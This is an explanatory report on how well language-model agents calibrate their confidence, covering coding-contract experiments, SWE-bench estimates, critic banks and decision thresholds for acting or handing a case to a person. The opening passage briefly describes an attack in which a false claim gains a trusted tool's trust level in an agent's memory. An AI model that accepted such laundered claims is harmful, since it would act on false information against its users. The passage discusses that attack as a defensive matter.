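The attack's success rate returned to 100% when the false claim passed through a tool that the agent trusted, because the claim then inherited the tool's trust level. To prevent this, the memory would have to trace each claim back to its original source through every tool that handled it. Singh describes this tracking but did not build a working system. The simulations also assumed that every channel already had the right trust level.

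Capping trust can lower accuracy even without an attacker, because true corrections can also arrive through untrusted channels. When Singh sent correct updates through a channel with a trust level of 0.3, accuracy on conflicting facts fell from 100% to 54%. A customer might use such a channel to email the refund agent that the shop has the wrong delivery address. The agent shouldn't overwrite the record because of the email alone, but the email can prompt it to check the address with the courier.

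## Whether language-model agents update their confidence on outcomes

A program can apply the beta update exactly, but a language model given its past results in its prompt may lower its stated confidence after a failure by the right amount, too little or not at all. Researchers have tested this mainly on coding tasks, where a test suite shows whether each attempt succeeded.

### Nine coding contracts

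In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine contracts in a row, each for one Python programming task. For each one, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. An accepted contract paid $1 if the code passed every test and cost $1 if it failed any. The model then saw the result and its total profit, and the whole history stayed in its prompt.

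The tasks came from two pools, 271 that every model could solve and 193 that none could. Each of the nine contracts could come from either pool, which gives 2⁹ = 512 sequences, and each model played all of them. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the researchers had built the pools, so for those models they replaced the tasks that didn't fit their pool. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average. One that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would accept half the contracts and earn an average of $0.50 per contract offered.

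Every model was still overconfident at the ninth contract, with an average stated confidence above 0.5. For comparison, a beta update that starts at 0.90 with a prior worth two cases gives 0.58 after four passes and four failures. The models differed much more in their decisions than in their confidence.

| Change over nine contracts | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Almost none | Fell somewhat |
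| Share of contracts accepted | Almost none | Fell to about half by the fifth contract |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | Rose slightly | No improvement |
| Profit per contract | Stayed near zero | Rose |

Profits also rose sharply for the other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models, so a more capable model didn't always respond better to its results. AUROC rose slightly for most models and fell for several of the smaller ones.

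The prompt told the models to treat earlier failures as a sign of overconfidence and to be more careful. Agents without this reminder might respond less to failures. The models also saw no result for contracts they declined, so a model that became too cautious would get no evidence of its mistake. A refund agent that hands over every partial return has the same problem, because it gets no new results of its own on partial returns.

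### Why profit rose without better discrimination

A model can earn more from the same ranking of tasks by accepting fewer of them. Let a be the share of solvable tasks that it accepts, and b the share of unsolvable ones. Half the tasks are solvable, so the average profit per contract offered, in dollars, is

$$\frac{a}{2}-\frac{b}{2}=\frac{a-b}{2}$$

Suppose a model states 0.9 confidence on 70% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the unsolvable ones, and 0.7 on all the others. If it accepts contracts when its confidence is above 0.5, it accepts all of them and earns nothing on average. If it lowers every confidence by 0.25, only the first group stays above 0.5, and it earns $0.20 per contract. It would earn the same if it kept its original confidences and raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8. Its AUROC is 0.70 in all three cases.

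In many of the larger models, the share of contracts accepted fell much more than stated confidence. Barkan and colleagues grouped each model's decisions by its profit so far and found the confidence threshold that best separated accepted from declined contracts in each group. These thresholds matched nearly all decisions. The researchers used them to calculate how each model weighed gains against losses. For example, a model with no profit yet that accepts contracts only when its confidence is above 0.75 acts as if losing $1 were three times as bad as gaining $1 is good, because 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3. By this measure, every model was risk-averse.

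Another possible explanation for the thresholds is that the model corrected for its overconfidence in its decisions while still stating inflated numbers. If a model succeeds only half the time when it states 0.75, accepting only above 0.75 maximises profit, even without any aversion to risk. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, but under either one, an operator who watched only the stated confidence would miss most of the change.

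These results come from older models, the newest being GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models up to mid-2026, so the gaps may be smaller now. Current agents usually work with hidden reasoning on, but the contract experiment turned it off because a model could otherwise have solved the task before stating its confidence.

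### Confidence during a long task

An agent working on a long task also gets evidence along the way, such as error messages and test results. Barkan and colleagues tested ten versions of OpenAI and Claude models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls, and after every call it stated its chance of eventually fixing the issue.

The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates solved tasks from failed ones, rose in the early steps and later fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose faster on tasks they eventually solved than on tasks they failed, but late in the run it was high on both. Several Sonnet models separated solved from failed tasks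 much better when asked to assess the finished fix. Most OpenAI models got better at separating them during the run. Reasoning models did no better than the others, although this experiment let them reason.

Lin and colleagues also found overconfidence late in a run, using a different method. They tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps and measured calibration separately at several checkpoints. Averaging over all checkpoints hid overconfidence that appeared only late.

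Averaging across steps can hide calibration errors. Suppose an agent states 0.7 confidence in success at both step 5 and step 40. Of 100 runs checked at step 5, 90 eventually succeed, and of 100 checked at step 40, 50 do. The pooled success rate is 0.70, so the pooled calibration error is zero, even though the agent is underconfident by 0.20 at step 5 and overconfident by 0.20 at step 40. This can happen in long runs because easy tasks finish early, so the tasks still going at step 40 are mostly hard ones.

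Lin and colleagues also found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently do better than a baseline that used only the step number. An operator should therefore check whether an agent's confidence adds any information beyond the step number.

### Estimates before, during and after a task

In February 2026, Kaddour and colleagues reported a similar test on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which requires larger changes to the code. A second copy of the same model, which could read files but not run the code, made the estimates. It received only the issue and the code before the task, the work so far during the task, and the finished patch (the proposed code change) afterwards.

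| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the task | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted a quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Predicted three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Predicted after the task | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

The fall in confidence during the task was nearly the same for successes and failures, so it is weak evidence of learning. Confidence fell in 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's runs and 97% of Claude Opus 4.5's, and the average for successful runs stayed within 0.05 of the average for failed ones. GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error still dropped from 0.32 to 0.19, because its lower estimates were closer to its 35% success rate, but its AUROC stayed at 0.53. Only Gemini 3 Pro got better at telling successes from failures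 during the run, with its AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64. For GPT and Claude, a rule that stopped runs when confidence fell would have stopped runs headed for success about as often as runs headed for failure.

Claude models grew more confident during the work in one study and less confident in the other. The studies used different Claude models and different tasks. In the first, the working agent rated itself, while in the second, a separate copy was told to review the work for signs of confusion. Any of these differences could explain the opposite results.

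Confidence jumped again once the estimator saw the finished patch, from 17% to 61% for Claude Opus 4.5. Seeing the patch didn't improve discrimination. AUROC was slightly higher before the task than after it for all three models (0.62 against 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex, for example), though with 100 tasks these differences could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from the task's difficulty. In one case, the estimator gave 45% before the task because the model would have to know an exact setting name without being able to look it up. After seeing a neat patch that turned out to be wrong, it raised its estimate to 82%.

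### Asking for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues then asked the reviewing copy to search for bugs before giving its estimate, instead of asking it whether the patch was correct. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. The cost per review rose from $0.23 to $0.52.

Whether the search for bugs was worth the money depends on how it changed the estimates. Simple recalibration, like relabelling the invented agent B's scores, adjusts the estimates to fit past outcomes but keeps their order, so AUROC stays the same. If the search lowers the estimates for good and bad patches equally, recalibration can achieve the same result at almost no cost.

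| Model | Average fall on good patches | Average fall on bad patches | AUROC without and with the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.58, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.51, 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.55, 0.64 |

For GPT-5.2-Codex, the two falls were nearly equal. Recalibrating its ordinary estimates with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, reduced its calibration error to 0.01, far below the 0.30 from the search for bugs. Because their AUROC was only 0.58, the recalibrated estimates must mostly lie near the 35% success rate, so they would be of little use for judging any single patch.

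When looking for bugs, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 lowered their estimates more on bad patches than on good ones. Recalibration couldn't have done this, because it gives two patches with the same original estimate the same new one. In one case, an ordinary review put the chance of success at 85% for a one-line fix that added a missing field to a search. The review that looked for bugs found that another part of the code would still drop the field and put the chance at 25%, and the patch failed. The difference in how far estimates fell for good and bad patches was not statistically significant for either model, so the evidence that looking for bugs helped them tell the two apart is only suggestive.

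All three models remained overconfident even after the search. A small test on 25 tasks made it unlikely that a preference for their own work was part of the cause. Both models tested rated GPT-5.2-Codex's patches above Gemini 3 Pro's, GPT by 23 percentage points and Gemini by 19. Both were overconfident about both sets of patches.

### Reflection that raises confidence

Many agents review their plans before acting, without a new outcome to learn from. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* tested such a system on ALFWorld, the text game of household chores. At each step, the agent states its confidence and its doubts. If its confidence is below a threshold, the system returns those doubts to the agent and asks for a better action. The system follows three parallel paths, with up to three rounds on each, and chooses the action with the best combination of confidence and agreement between paths.

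Reflection raised confidence in 91.5% to 99.5% of cases, depending on the threshold and how much history the agent could see. A rise can be justified if the agent has found a better action, but confidence often rose more in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded. This is partly because successful runs usually started with confidence near 1 and had little room to rise. The rest of the gap came from "delusional confirmation", the paper's term for an agent producing a plausible but wrong justification and becoming more confident, for example going from 0.5 to 0.9.

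The procedure also biases confidence upward. Each path keeps revising while its confidence is below the threshold, and the final choice favours actions with high confidence. As with the shop's dashboard, stopping at a high number makes it more likely that the number is too high.

Reflection still helped the agent solve more tasks. On 140 tasks, the full system solved 20 that a standard agent failed, and failed 5 that the standard agent solved. The full system solved 74.3% of the tasks, while a version that remembered its earlier doubts but never reflected solved 65.7%. However, the calibration error of the last stated confidence was higher with reflection (0.174) than without it (0.109). An operator could therefore keep reflection for the better actions and recalibrate the stated confidence.

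The five losses show how a model can respond badly to criticism that contains no evidence. In one run, the agent had correctly found a pen, but its confidence was slightly below the threshold. After the request to reflect, it considered that the object might be a pencil, went to search a drawer and ran out of steps. The paper suggests that models sometimes read a request to reflect as a hint that they were wrong. Llama 3.1 8B showed a related weakness in Pal and colleagues' test, where it gave up its confident answers most readily. A reviewer that names a specific defect, such as the dropped search field, gives the agent something to check.

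### Putting past outcomes in the prompt

If a model doesn't update reliably, an operator can record its results outside the model. The simplest version adds a summary of past successes and failures to the prompt. Barkan and colleagues describe a method by Fang, Zhao and Cheng (2025) that uses such summaries to improve calibration. The main weakness of this approach is that the model may still not adjust its confidence. In the contract experiment, the models saw their full history, and GPT-4.1 hardly changed its confidence. A pass rate calculated outside the model avoids this problem, but it gives the same confidence to every case of the same kind.

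*Critic Experience Bank* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses individual past cases instead. Before an agent takes a step, such as clicking a button, a second call to the same model acts as a critic and estimates whether the step will advance the task. Afterward, the model reviews the whole run and labels each step productive or unproductive by majority vote over five passes. The system stores each step with its label, what happened next and the critic's original confidence. For each new step, the system gives the critic the two most similar productive steps and the two most similar unproductive ones from storage.

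The researchers tested this method with GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-Next on web, phone and command-line tasks. Compared with six other training-free methods, it had the best or joint best calibration error, Brier score and AUROC in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark. The table shows which parts of the method helped GPT-5.4 on Mind2Web, a set of recorded web tasks.

| Past steps shown to the critic | Calibration error | AUROC |
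|---|---|---|
| None | 0.318 | 0.672 |
| Similar productive steps only | 0.241 | 0.671 |
| Randomly chosen steps | 0.218 | 0.682 |
| Similar steps of both kinds | 0.176 | 0.704 |

Random examples gave about 70% of the full improvement in calibration error. Much of the benefit therefore came from seeing how past steps had turned out and how the critic had misjudged them, even when those steps had little to do with the new one. Choosing similar steps improved calibration further and accounted for most of the small gain in discrimination. The bank of past steps starts empty, and the advantage of a critic with the bank over one without it grew over a stream of 150 tasks.

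The critic has to learn from the model's own labels, which can be wrong. When Zeng and colleagues replaced them with the correct labels, the calibration error on Mind2Web fell only from 0.176 to 0.169, so the model's labels had already given 95% of the improvement possible with correct ones. On AMEX, a set of phone tasks, they gave 61%. The same model serves as both critic and labeller, so it may miss the same mistake in both roles. The bank would then store the mistake as evidence that similar steps work.

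Showing equal numbers of productive and unproductive steps could also mislead the critic about a very reliable agent. The refund agent has passed 36 of 40 cases, but this method would give a critic two passes and two failures. In the paper's benchmarks, between 16% and 69% of steps were productive, so the results don't show how the method works at 90%. An operator could avoid the problem by also giving the critic the overall pass rate.

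Better confidence estimates led to only modest practical gains. In a simulation on Mind2Web, a perfect reviewer corrected the three steps with the lowest confidence in each task. Success rose from 2.1% to 23.7% when the steps were chosen using the bank, and to 22.8% when they were chosen using the agent's ordinary stated confidence. Choosing the steps with full knowledge of the errors would have given 34.9%. The simulation used recorded runs, so correcting a step didn't change what happened next, whereas it would in a live run.

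### Calibrating whole runs

Zhang and colleagues fitted a method called Holistic Trajectory Calibration to the traces and outcomes of complete agent runs. It converts the probabilities that the model gave to its own words into 48 measurements, such as how confidence changed between steps, how much it varied within a step and how it looked at the beginning and end. A logistic regression then uses these measurements to estimate the probability that the run succeeded. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the method reduced calibration error from 0.454 for stated confidence to 0.102 and raised AUROC from 0.593 to 0.706.

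Its performance on new tasks is less dependable. The table compares a calibrator trained on other tasks with one trained on the same benchmark.

| Trained on | Used on | Calibration error (trained on the same benchmark) | AUROC (trained on the same benchmark) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 (0.082) | 0.732 (0.729) |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 (0.102) | 0.629 (0.706) |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.504 (0.031) | 0.645 (0.644) |
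| Seven other benchmarks | GAIA | 0.118 (0.142) | 0.647 (0.686) |

The calibrator worked well when moved between SimpleQA and HotpotQA, which both ask factual questions. When moved from MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, to Humanity's Last Exam, it kept its ability to rank the runs but was badly calibrated, giving confidence estimates far too high for a benchmark on which agents usually fail.

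This kind of error is fairly easy to repair. Forty checked outcomes from the new task would be enough to estimate its pass rate to within about ten percentage points, and shifting all the confidence estimates to match would remove most of a calibration error of 0.50. The errors after the move from SimpleQA to GPQA are harder to repair because discrimination fell too, and shifting all the estimates can't restore it. If the shop gave its refund agent warranty claims to handle, it would have to check some of them to know which of these two problems it had.

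The calibrator trained on a wide mix of tasks from seven other benchmarks had a lower calibration error on GAIA than one trained on GAIA itself, but its AUROC and Brier score were worse.

The method also needs the model's word probabilities, which many providers don't supply. Even when a provider does, they can be missing from some responses. When Zeng and colleagues requested them from GPT-5.4 during live web tasks, 46% of the responses had none.

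### Comparing repeated runs

An operator who has no labelled outcomes for a new task can compare several runs of the same case. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested this on customer-service and other tool-use tasks with five models, including the newer MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3.5-9B. They ran each task three extra times and measured how much the runs agreed, by comparing the sets of tools used or by asking another model whether the runs had reached the same outcome. These measures were often the best predictors of success. Among methods that need little compute, the best in most settings was to show the model its finished run and ask whether it had succeeded.

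Scores based on word probabilities depended heavily on how the researchers combined the agent's turns. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, one such score had an AUROC of 0.23 when it used only the first turn and 0.73 when it averaged over all turns. An operator would need labelled outcomes to know which version to trust. No type of score was reliable for every model and task type. Agreement between runs can't reveal errors that the agent makes every time. Repeated runs must use a copy of the shop's system, because otherwise the agent might pay the same refund four times.

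## The confidence needed to act at low and high stakes

With a uniform prior, 36 passes and 4 failures give the refund agent a confidence of 0.881 that it will handle the next refund correctly. Whether that is high enough to act on depends on how much harm a mistake would do and on what else the agent could do. An operator who can estimate both can calculate the confidence the agent needs.

### Deriving the threshold

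Suppose a right action gains 1, a wrong action loses λ, and abstaining is worth 0. If the agent's confidence is c, acting has a positive expected value when

$$c-(1-c)\lambda>0\quad\Rightarrow\quad c>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The confidence threshold for acting is 0.5 if a mistake does as much harm as a success does good (λ = 1), 0.9 if it does 9 times as much (λ = 9), and 0.99 if it does 99 times as much (λ = 99). With a confidence of 0.881, the refund agent should act only if λ is below 0.881/0.119, or about 7.4.

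Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, use this threshold and also calculate the expected loss from being on the wrong side of it:

$$(1+\lambda)\left|\,c-\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\right|$$

If the refund agent acts at λ = 9, where its confidence is slightly too low to justify acting, it does worse than abstaining by an average of only 0.19 per case. If it acts at λ = 99, it does worse by 10.9. Small errors in confidence therefore matter more at high stakes. Overstating confidence by 0.02 can lower the agent's average result by at most 0.2 per case at λ = 9, but by up to 2 at λ = 99.

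The rule is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, studied pattern-recognition systems that can decline to classify an item. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the cost-based version, in which the system abstains when the expected loss from classifying an item exceeds the loss from rejecting it. If the loss is 1 for an error and d for a rejection, the system answers only when 1 − c is at most d. This is the same rule with d = 1/(1 + λ), because abstaining leaves the agent 1 worse off than succeeding, and a mistake leaves it 1 + λ worse off.

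### The cost of asking or handing over

Abstaining is rarely free. *Learning with Rejection* gives the examples of ordering more medical tests and passing a phone call to a human representative. If a right action gains g, a wrong one loses L, and asking or handing over costs a, the agent should act when

$$cg-(1-c)L>-a\quad\Rightarrow\quad c>\frac{L-a}{g+L}$$

The table applies this to two of the refund agent's tasks, using invented costs. The first is suggesting a label for a customer's message, such as "damaged item", which staff can easily change. The second is sending a large payment.

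| | Suggest a label | Send a large payment |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if right (g) | 1 | 1 |
| Loss if wrong (L) | 1 | 200 |
| Cost of asking (a) | 0.5 | 5 |
| Confidence needed | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| Expected value of acting at 0.881 | 0.76 | −22.9 |
| Value of asking | −0.5 | −5 |

The agent should suggest the label and ask about the payment. It would need another 126 passes in a row to reach the 0.97 confidence required to send the payment without asking. At its present confidence of 0.881, it should act without asking only if a mistake would cost less than about 49. Both columns depend on 0.881 applying to the task, which is doubtful for a large payment if the 40 checked cases were mostly small refunds.

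The cost a is a net cost. If a member of staff would complete the payment correctly, gaining 1, but spend time worth 6, then a is 5. If abstaining has a positive value, a is negative. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tell models that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.4. Here a is −0.4, so the formula gives a threshold of (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7.

*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the harm of interrupting someone from the burden of answering and the loss of privacy. The size of each depends on the circumstances. If ten customers are already waiting for the shop's only human reviewer, handing over an eleventh case causes more delay than usual, so the agent should need less confidence to act.

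### When doing nothing is also costly

High stakes raise the confidence an agent needs to act when the danger comes from acting, and lower it when the danger comes from doing nothing. Suppose the refund agent also watches the shop's bank account at night and sees a series of payments that might be theft. It can freeze the account until morning. If the payments are theft, doing nothing costs 200 and freezing the account prevents the loss. If they are legitimate, freezing the account costs 20 because customers get their money late.

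With s for the cost of inaction when action was needed, the agent should act when

$$cg-(1-c)L>-cs\quad\Rightarrow\quad c>\frac{L}{g+s+L}$$

Here g is 0, s is 200 and L is 20, so the threshold is 20/220, or about 0.09. The amount of money at risk is the same as with the large payment, but the agent should act even if it thinks theft is unlikely.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, takes a more extreme example from Plato. If knowledge is worth about a thousand times the effort of looking for it, looking is rational even when the chance of finding it is 0.001. Zong and colleagues describe an injured person who asks a friend how long they have to file a claim. The friend might reasonably answer if they have just filed a case in the same court, the deadline is close, and the injured person can't afford a lawyer.

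An agent needs permission to act even when its calculation favours acting. Tang and colleagues treat authorisation as a hard limit, so an agent may compare the expected values only of actions that someone has allowed. The shop would therefore have to authorise emergency freezes in advance. Tang and colleagues also exclude any action whose chance of causing a severe loss exceeds a set maximum.

### Choosing between several alternatives

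Besides paying or asking, an agent that is unsure about a payment can decline the claim, pass it to a person, or take a step that someone can still reverse. Suppose refusing a valid claim costs the shop 20 in complaints and lost business, and refusing an invalid one costs nothing. The shop can also hold a payment overnight at a cost of 1. During the delay, a routine comparison with warehouse records stops 90% of wrong payments before the money leaves, so the average loss from a wrong payment falls from 200 to 20.

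| Option | Expected value at confidence c | Value at 0.881 | Best when c is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline the claim | −20c | −17.6 | Below 0.25 |
| Hand over to a person | −5 | −5 | 0.25 to 0.76 |
| Hold overnight, then pay | 21c − 21 | −2.5 | 0.76 to 0.994 |
| Pay at once | 201c − 200 | −22.9 | Above 0.994 |

Each option's value is a straight line in c. Tang and colleagues point out that the best choice can then change only where two lines cross. For example, holding the payment becomes better than handing it over at c ≈ 0.76, where 21c − 21 = −5.

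The overnight hold changes two thresholds. Without it, the agent would hand over every case between 0.25 and 0.97. With it, the agent can handle most of the upper part of that range alone, but it needs 0.994 instead of 0.97 to pay at once, because it now has a better alternative. These changes depend on the overnight comparison, because the hold only delays mistakes if nobody looks for them before the money leaves.

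Waiting can also be worthwhile when new evidence, such as a courier's scan, is likely to arrive unprompted. Tang and colleagues therefore count the chance to act later as part of the value of staying silent. That chance is worth little during a theft, because the money may be gone by morning.

### What a question is worth

A question can help the agent only by changing what it does next. Decision theorists call the expected improvement the value of information, an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. To calculate it, the agent finds the best action after each possible answer, averages the values of those actions weighted by the probability of each answer, and subtracts the value of the best action it could take without asking. The agent should ask if the result outweighs the burden of asking.

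Suppose the large payment is an instant transfer, so the shop can't hold it and the agent's best option is to hand the case over, which has a value of −5. The agent can first ask the warehouse whether the item came back. The warehouse's answer is right 95% of the time, whether or not the payment is due. If the warehouse says yes, the agent's confidence rises from 0.881 to 0.993, which is above the 0.97 needed to pay, so it pays. It hands the case over if the warehouse says no, because its confidence falls to 0.28. Having the answer raises the average value from −5 to −1.14, a gain of 3.86, so the agent should ask if asking reduces the value by 1.

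If the warehouse is right only 70% of the time, a yes raises confidence to 0.945. The agent would then hand over the payment whatever the answer, so asking has no value even if it is free. Tang and colleagues make the general point that information has no positive value if it doesn't change the agent's beliefs, its permissions or the value of its later choices. With these numbers, the warehouse has to be right more than 81% of the time for its answer to have any value, and more than 85% of the time if asking has a cost of 1.

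*CAPTURE* (2026) also allows for wrong answers. If an agent acts only on the answers it gets, it will be wrong as often as they are. It can do better by combining each answer with its earlier evidence, as the refund agent does here, than by using either alone.

How much the agent learns from asking also depends on whom it asks. A customer who wants a refund will usually say that the item was returned, whether or not it was, so the reply barely changes the agent's confidence. But the same customer is the best source on whether they would prefer a replacement. When a record can settle a fact, checking the record saves the customer's time and usually gives stronger evidence.

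Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built this calculation into agents running GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model estimates how likely each possible user intention is, then re-estimates those probabilities for each possible answer to each candidate question. The agent asks the question with the largest expected gain after subtracting a penalty for asking, and stops when no question has a positive net gain. One test combined guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing a disease, worth 10. With the same penalty per question, the agent kept asking about the disease for several rounds after a rule based only on confidence would have stopped.

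The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the combined test. The researchers compared their method with fixed numbers of questions and confidence thresholds, choosing the best settings separately for each cost.

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

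When the penalty for asking was 0.20, the best policy was to ask nothing, but the agent asked questions and lost points. With accurate probabilities, an agent that asks only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty can't do worse on average than one that never asks. The loss therefore suggests that the model overestimated how much it would learn, although chance may have contributed. Dong and colleagues also found that the models' probabilities were less well calibrated for diseases than for animals, and the disease questions carried most of the points.

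Their agent looks only one question ahead, which can make it stop too soon. A single warehouse check that is right 70% of the time is worth nothing to the refund agent, so an agent that valued each check separately would never make the first one. But two independent checks of that quality are together worth about 0.5, because two yeses would raise the refund agent's confidence to 0.976, which is enough to pay the refund.

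### The mean or the lower bound

All these calculations use the mean of the refund agent's distribution, 0.881, even though its 95% credible interval extends down to 0.77. For one isolated choice, this is correct. The value of acting is a straight line in θ, so its average depends only on the mean m:

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta g-(1-\theta)L]=mg-(1-m)L$$

Two agents with the same mean estimated success rate have the same odds of success on the next case, even if one has a record of 10 cases and the other of 10,000.

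Using the lower bound instead of the mean can lead an operator to abstain when acting is better on average. At λ = 5 the threshold is 0.83. The mean is above it, and acting gains 0.29 per case on average, but an operator who used the lower bound of 0.77 would abstain and gain nothing. The threshold already accounts for how serious a mistake is, so lowering the confidence as well counts that seriousness twice. The table shows the difference for a new agent that starts from a uniform prior and never fails.

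| Penalty ratio λ | Threshold | Passes needed for the mean to reach it | Passes needed for the one-sided 95% lower bound to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 4 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 8 | 28 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 98 | 298 |

The width of the distribution does matter when the operator can use what is learned from acting in later cases. Suppose a new agent has a mean of 0.5 and λ is 1.5, so the threshold is 0.6. Acting once loses 0.25 on average. But if that attempt passes, the mean rises to 0.67, and each further case gains 0.17 on average. A trial is therefore worthwhile if at least four more cases will follow. An agent with 500 passes and 500 failures also has a mean of 0.5, but one more pass would hardly change it, so a trial would not be worthwhile.

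Width also matters if the operator has promised to keep errors below some limit. A shop that has promised that at most 15% of refunds will be wrong needs to know how likely θ is to be below 0.85. For the refund agent, that probability is about 24%, even though the mean is 0.881. With 360 passes in 400 cases, it would be under 1%.

Many copies of one agent create a similar problem, because they share the same unknown θ. Imagine that 1,000 shops use the agent for one refund each, and that its vendor would go bankrupt after 130 failures. If θ is known to be 0.90, the chance of bankruptcy is about 0.1%. If θ is equally likely to be 0.85 or 0.95, the chance is about 48%. The expected number of failures is 100 in both cases, but a vendor that wants to avoid bankruptcy has to consider the uncertainty about θ as well as the average loss. It might release the agent to a few shops first.

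Finally, the mean can depend on a poorly justified prior. A uniform prior gives the refund agent a mean of 0.88, while the stronger prior centred on 0.5 from the earlier table gives 0.77. At a threshold of 0.83, the agent acts under the first prior but not the second. Noisy estimates also weaken the case for a single cutoff. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. It reports better results on multisensor remote-sensing images with a separate threshold for each class.

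### Cautious rules for unreliable probabilities

Some decision theorists argue that an agent with poor evidence shouldn't rely on a single probability. In *Risk's Place in Decision Rules*, Weirich illustrates the problem using two urns of 100 balls each. One holds 50 red and 50 green balls, and the other holds red and green in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whether red or green wins. No single probability can justify both preferences, because red and green would each have to be less than 50% likely in the second urn.

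Gärdenfors and Sahlin, in *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making*, propose a rule that permits this caution. The agent starts with every probability that its evidence doesn't exclude and discards those with too little support. For each option, it finds the lowest expected value over the remaining probabilities, then chooses the option whose lowest value is highest. If the remaining values of θ for the refund agent run from 0.77 to 0.96, the agent evaluates acting at θ = 0.77, which is the same as using the lower bound. At λ = 5, it abstains.

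Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, also allows several probabilities but rejects worst-case rules. Levi requires only that an option be best under at least one of the permitted probabilities. For the refund agent at λ = 5, the threshold of 0.83 lies between 0.77 and 0.96, so both acting and abstaining meet this requirement, which leaves the choice open.

Levi's example shows how a worst-case rule can go wrong. One bet wins $55 if a hypothesis is true and loses $45 if it is false. A second bet wins $55 if the hypothesis is false and loses $45 if it is true. Whatever the probability of the hypothesis, one of the bets has an expected gain of at least $5, so refusing both, which pays nothing, is never the best choice. But if the probability could be anything from 0 to 1, each bet's lowest expected value is a loss of $45, so a worst-case rule refuses both. For the same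 reason, an agent with two plausible fixes for a fault could try neither.

Weirich keeps expected utility and counts the risk itself as part of each outcome. People who dislike betting on an urn with unknown contents can value every result of that bet a little less. For the refund agent at λ = 5, abstaining becomes better only if the shop subtracts more than 0.29 per case from the value of acting. The shop must then state how much it would subtract for relying on a poorly tested agent, whereas a 95% bound sets that amount without anyone choosing it.

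For routine refunds, the mean is the better guide, because always acting on the lower bound gives up gains that the record supports. The case for caution is stronger when the record is short and reasonable priors lead to different decisions. Even then, the operator can often test the agent further before choosing a rule. Jeffrey criticises worst-case rules for treating nature as an opponent who wants the decision-maker to lose, but admits that extreme caution is sometimes wise and that nobody has a good account of when.

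### Whether stakes should change beliefs

Philosophers have debated a related issue under the name of inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Rudner (1953) argues in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists have to accept or reject hypotheses even though evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they must decide how much evidence is enough. That depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison takes stronger evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner concludes that making ethical judgments is part of doing science.

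Jeffrey replies that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. A batch of polio vaccine might go to children or to pet monkeys, and the probability that it is safe could be high enough for the monkeys but not for the children. No single decision to accept or reject the hypothesis that the vaccine is safe would suit both the doctor and the vet. If the scientist reports the probability, each can apply their own threshold.

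Rudner had anticipated this answer, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 must accept the hypothesis that it is 0.9, which requires a value judgment. Jeffrey denies that the scientist has to accept that hypothesis either, but considers this one of the strongest objections to his view. He also concedes that his view doesn't match ordinary science, since physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching probabilities to them.

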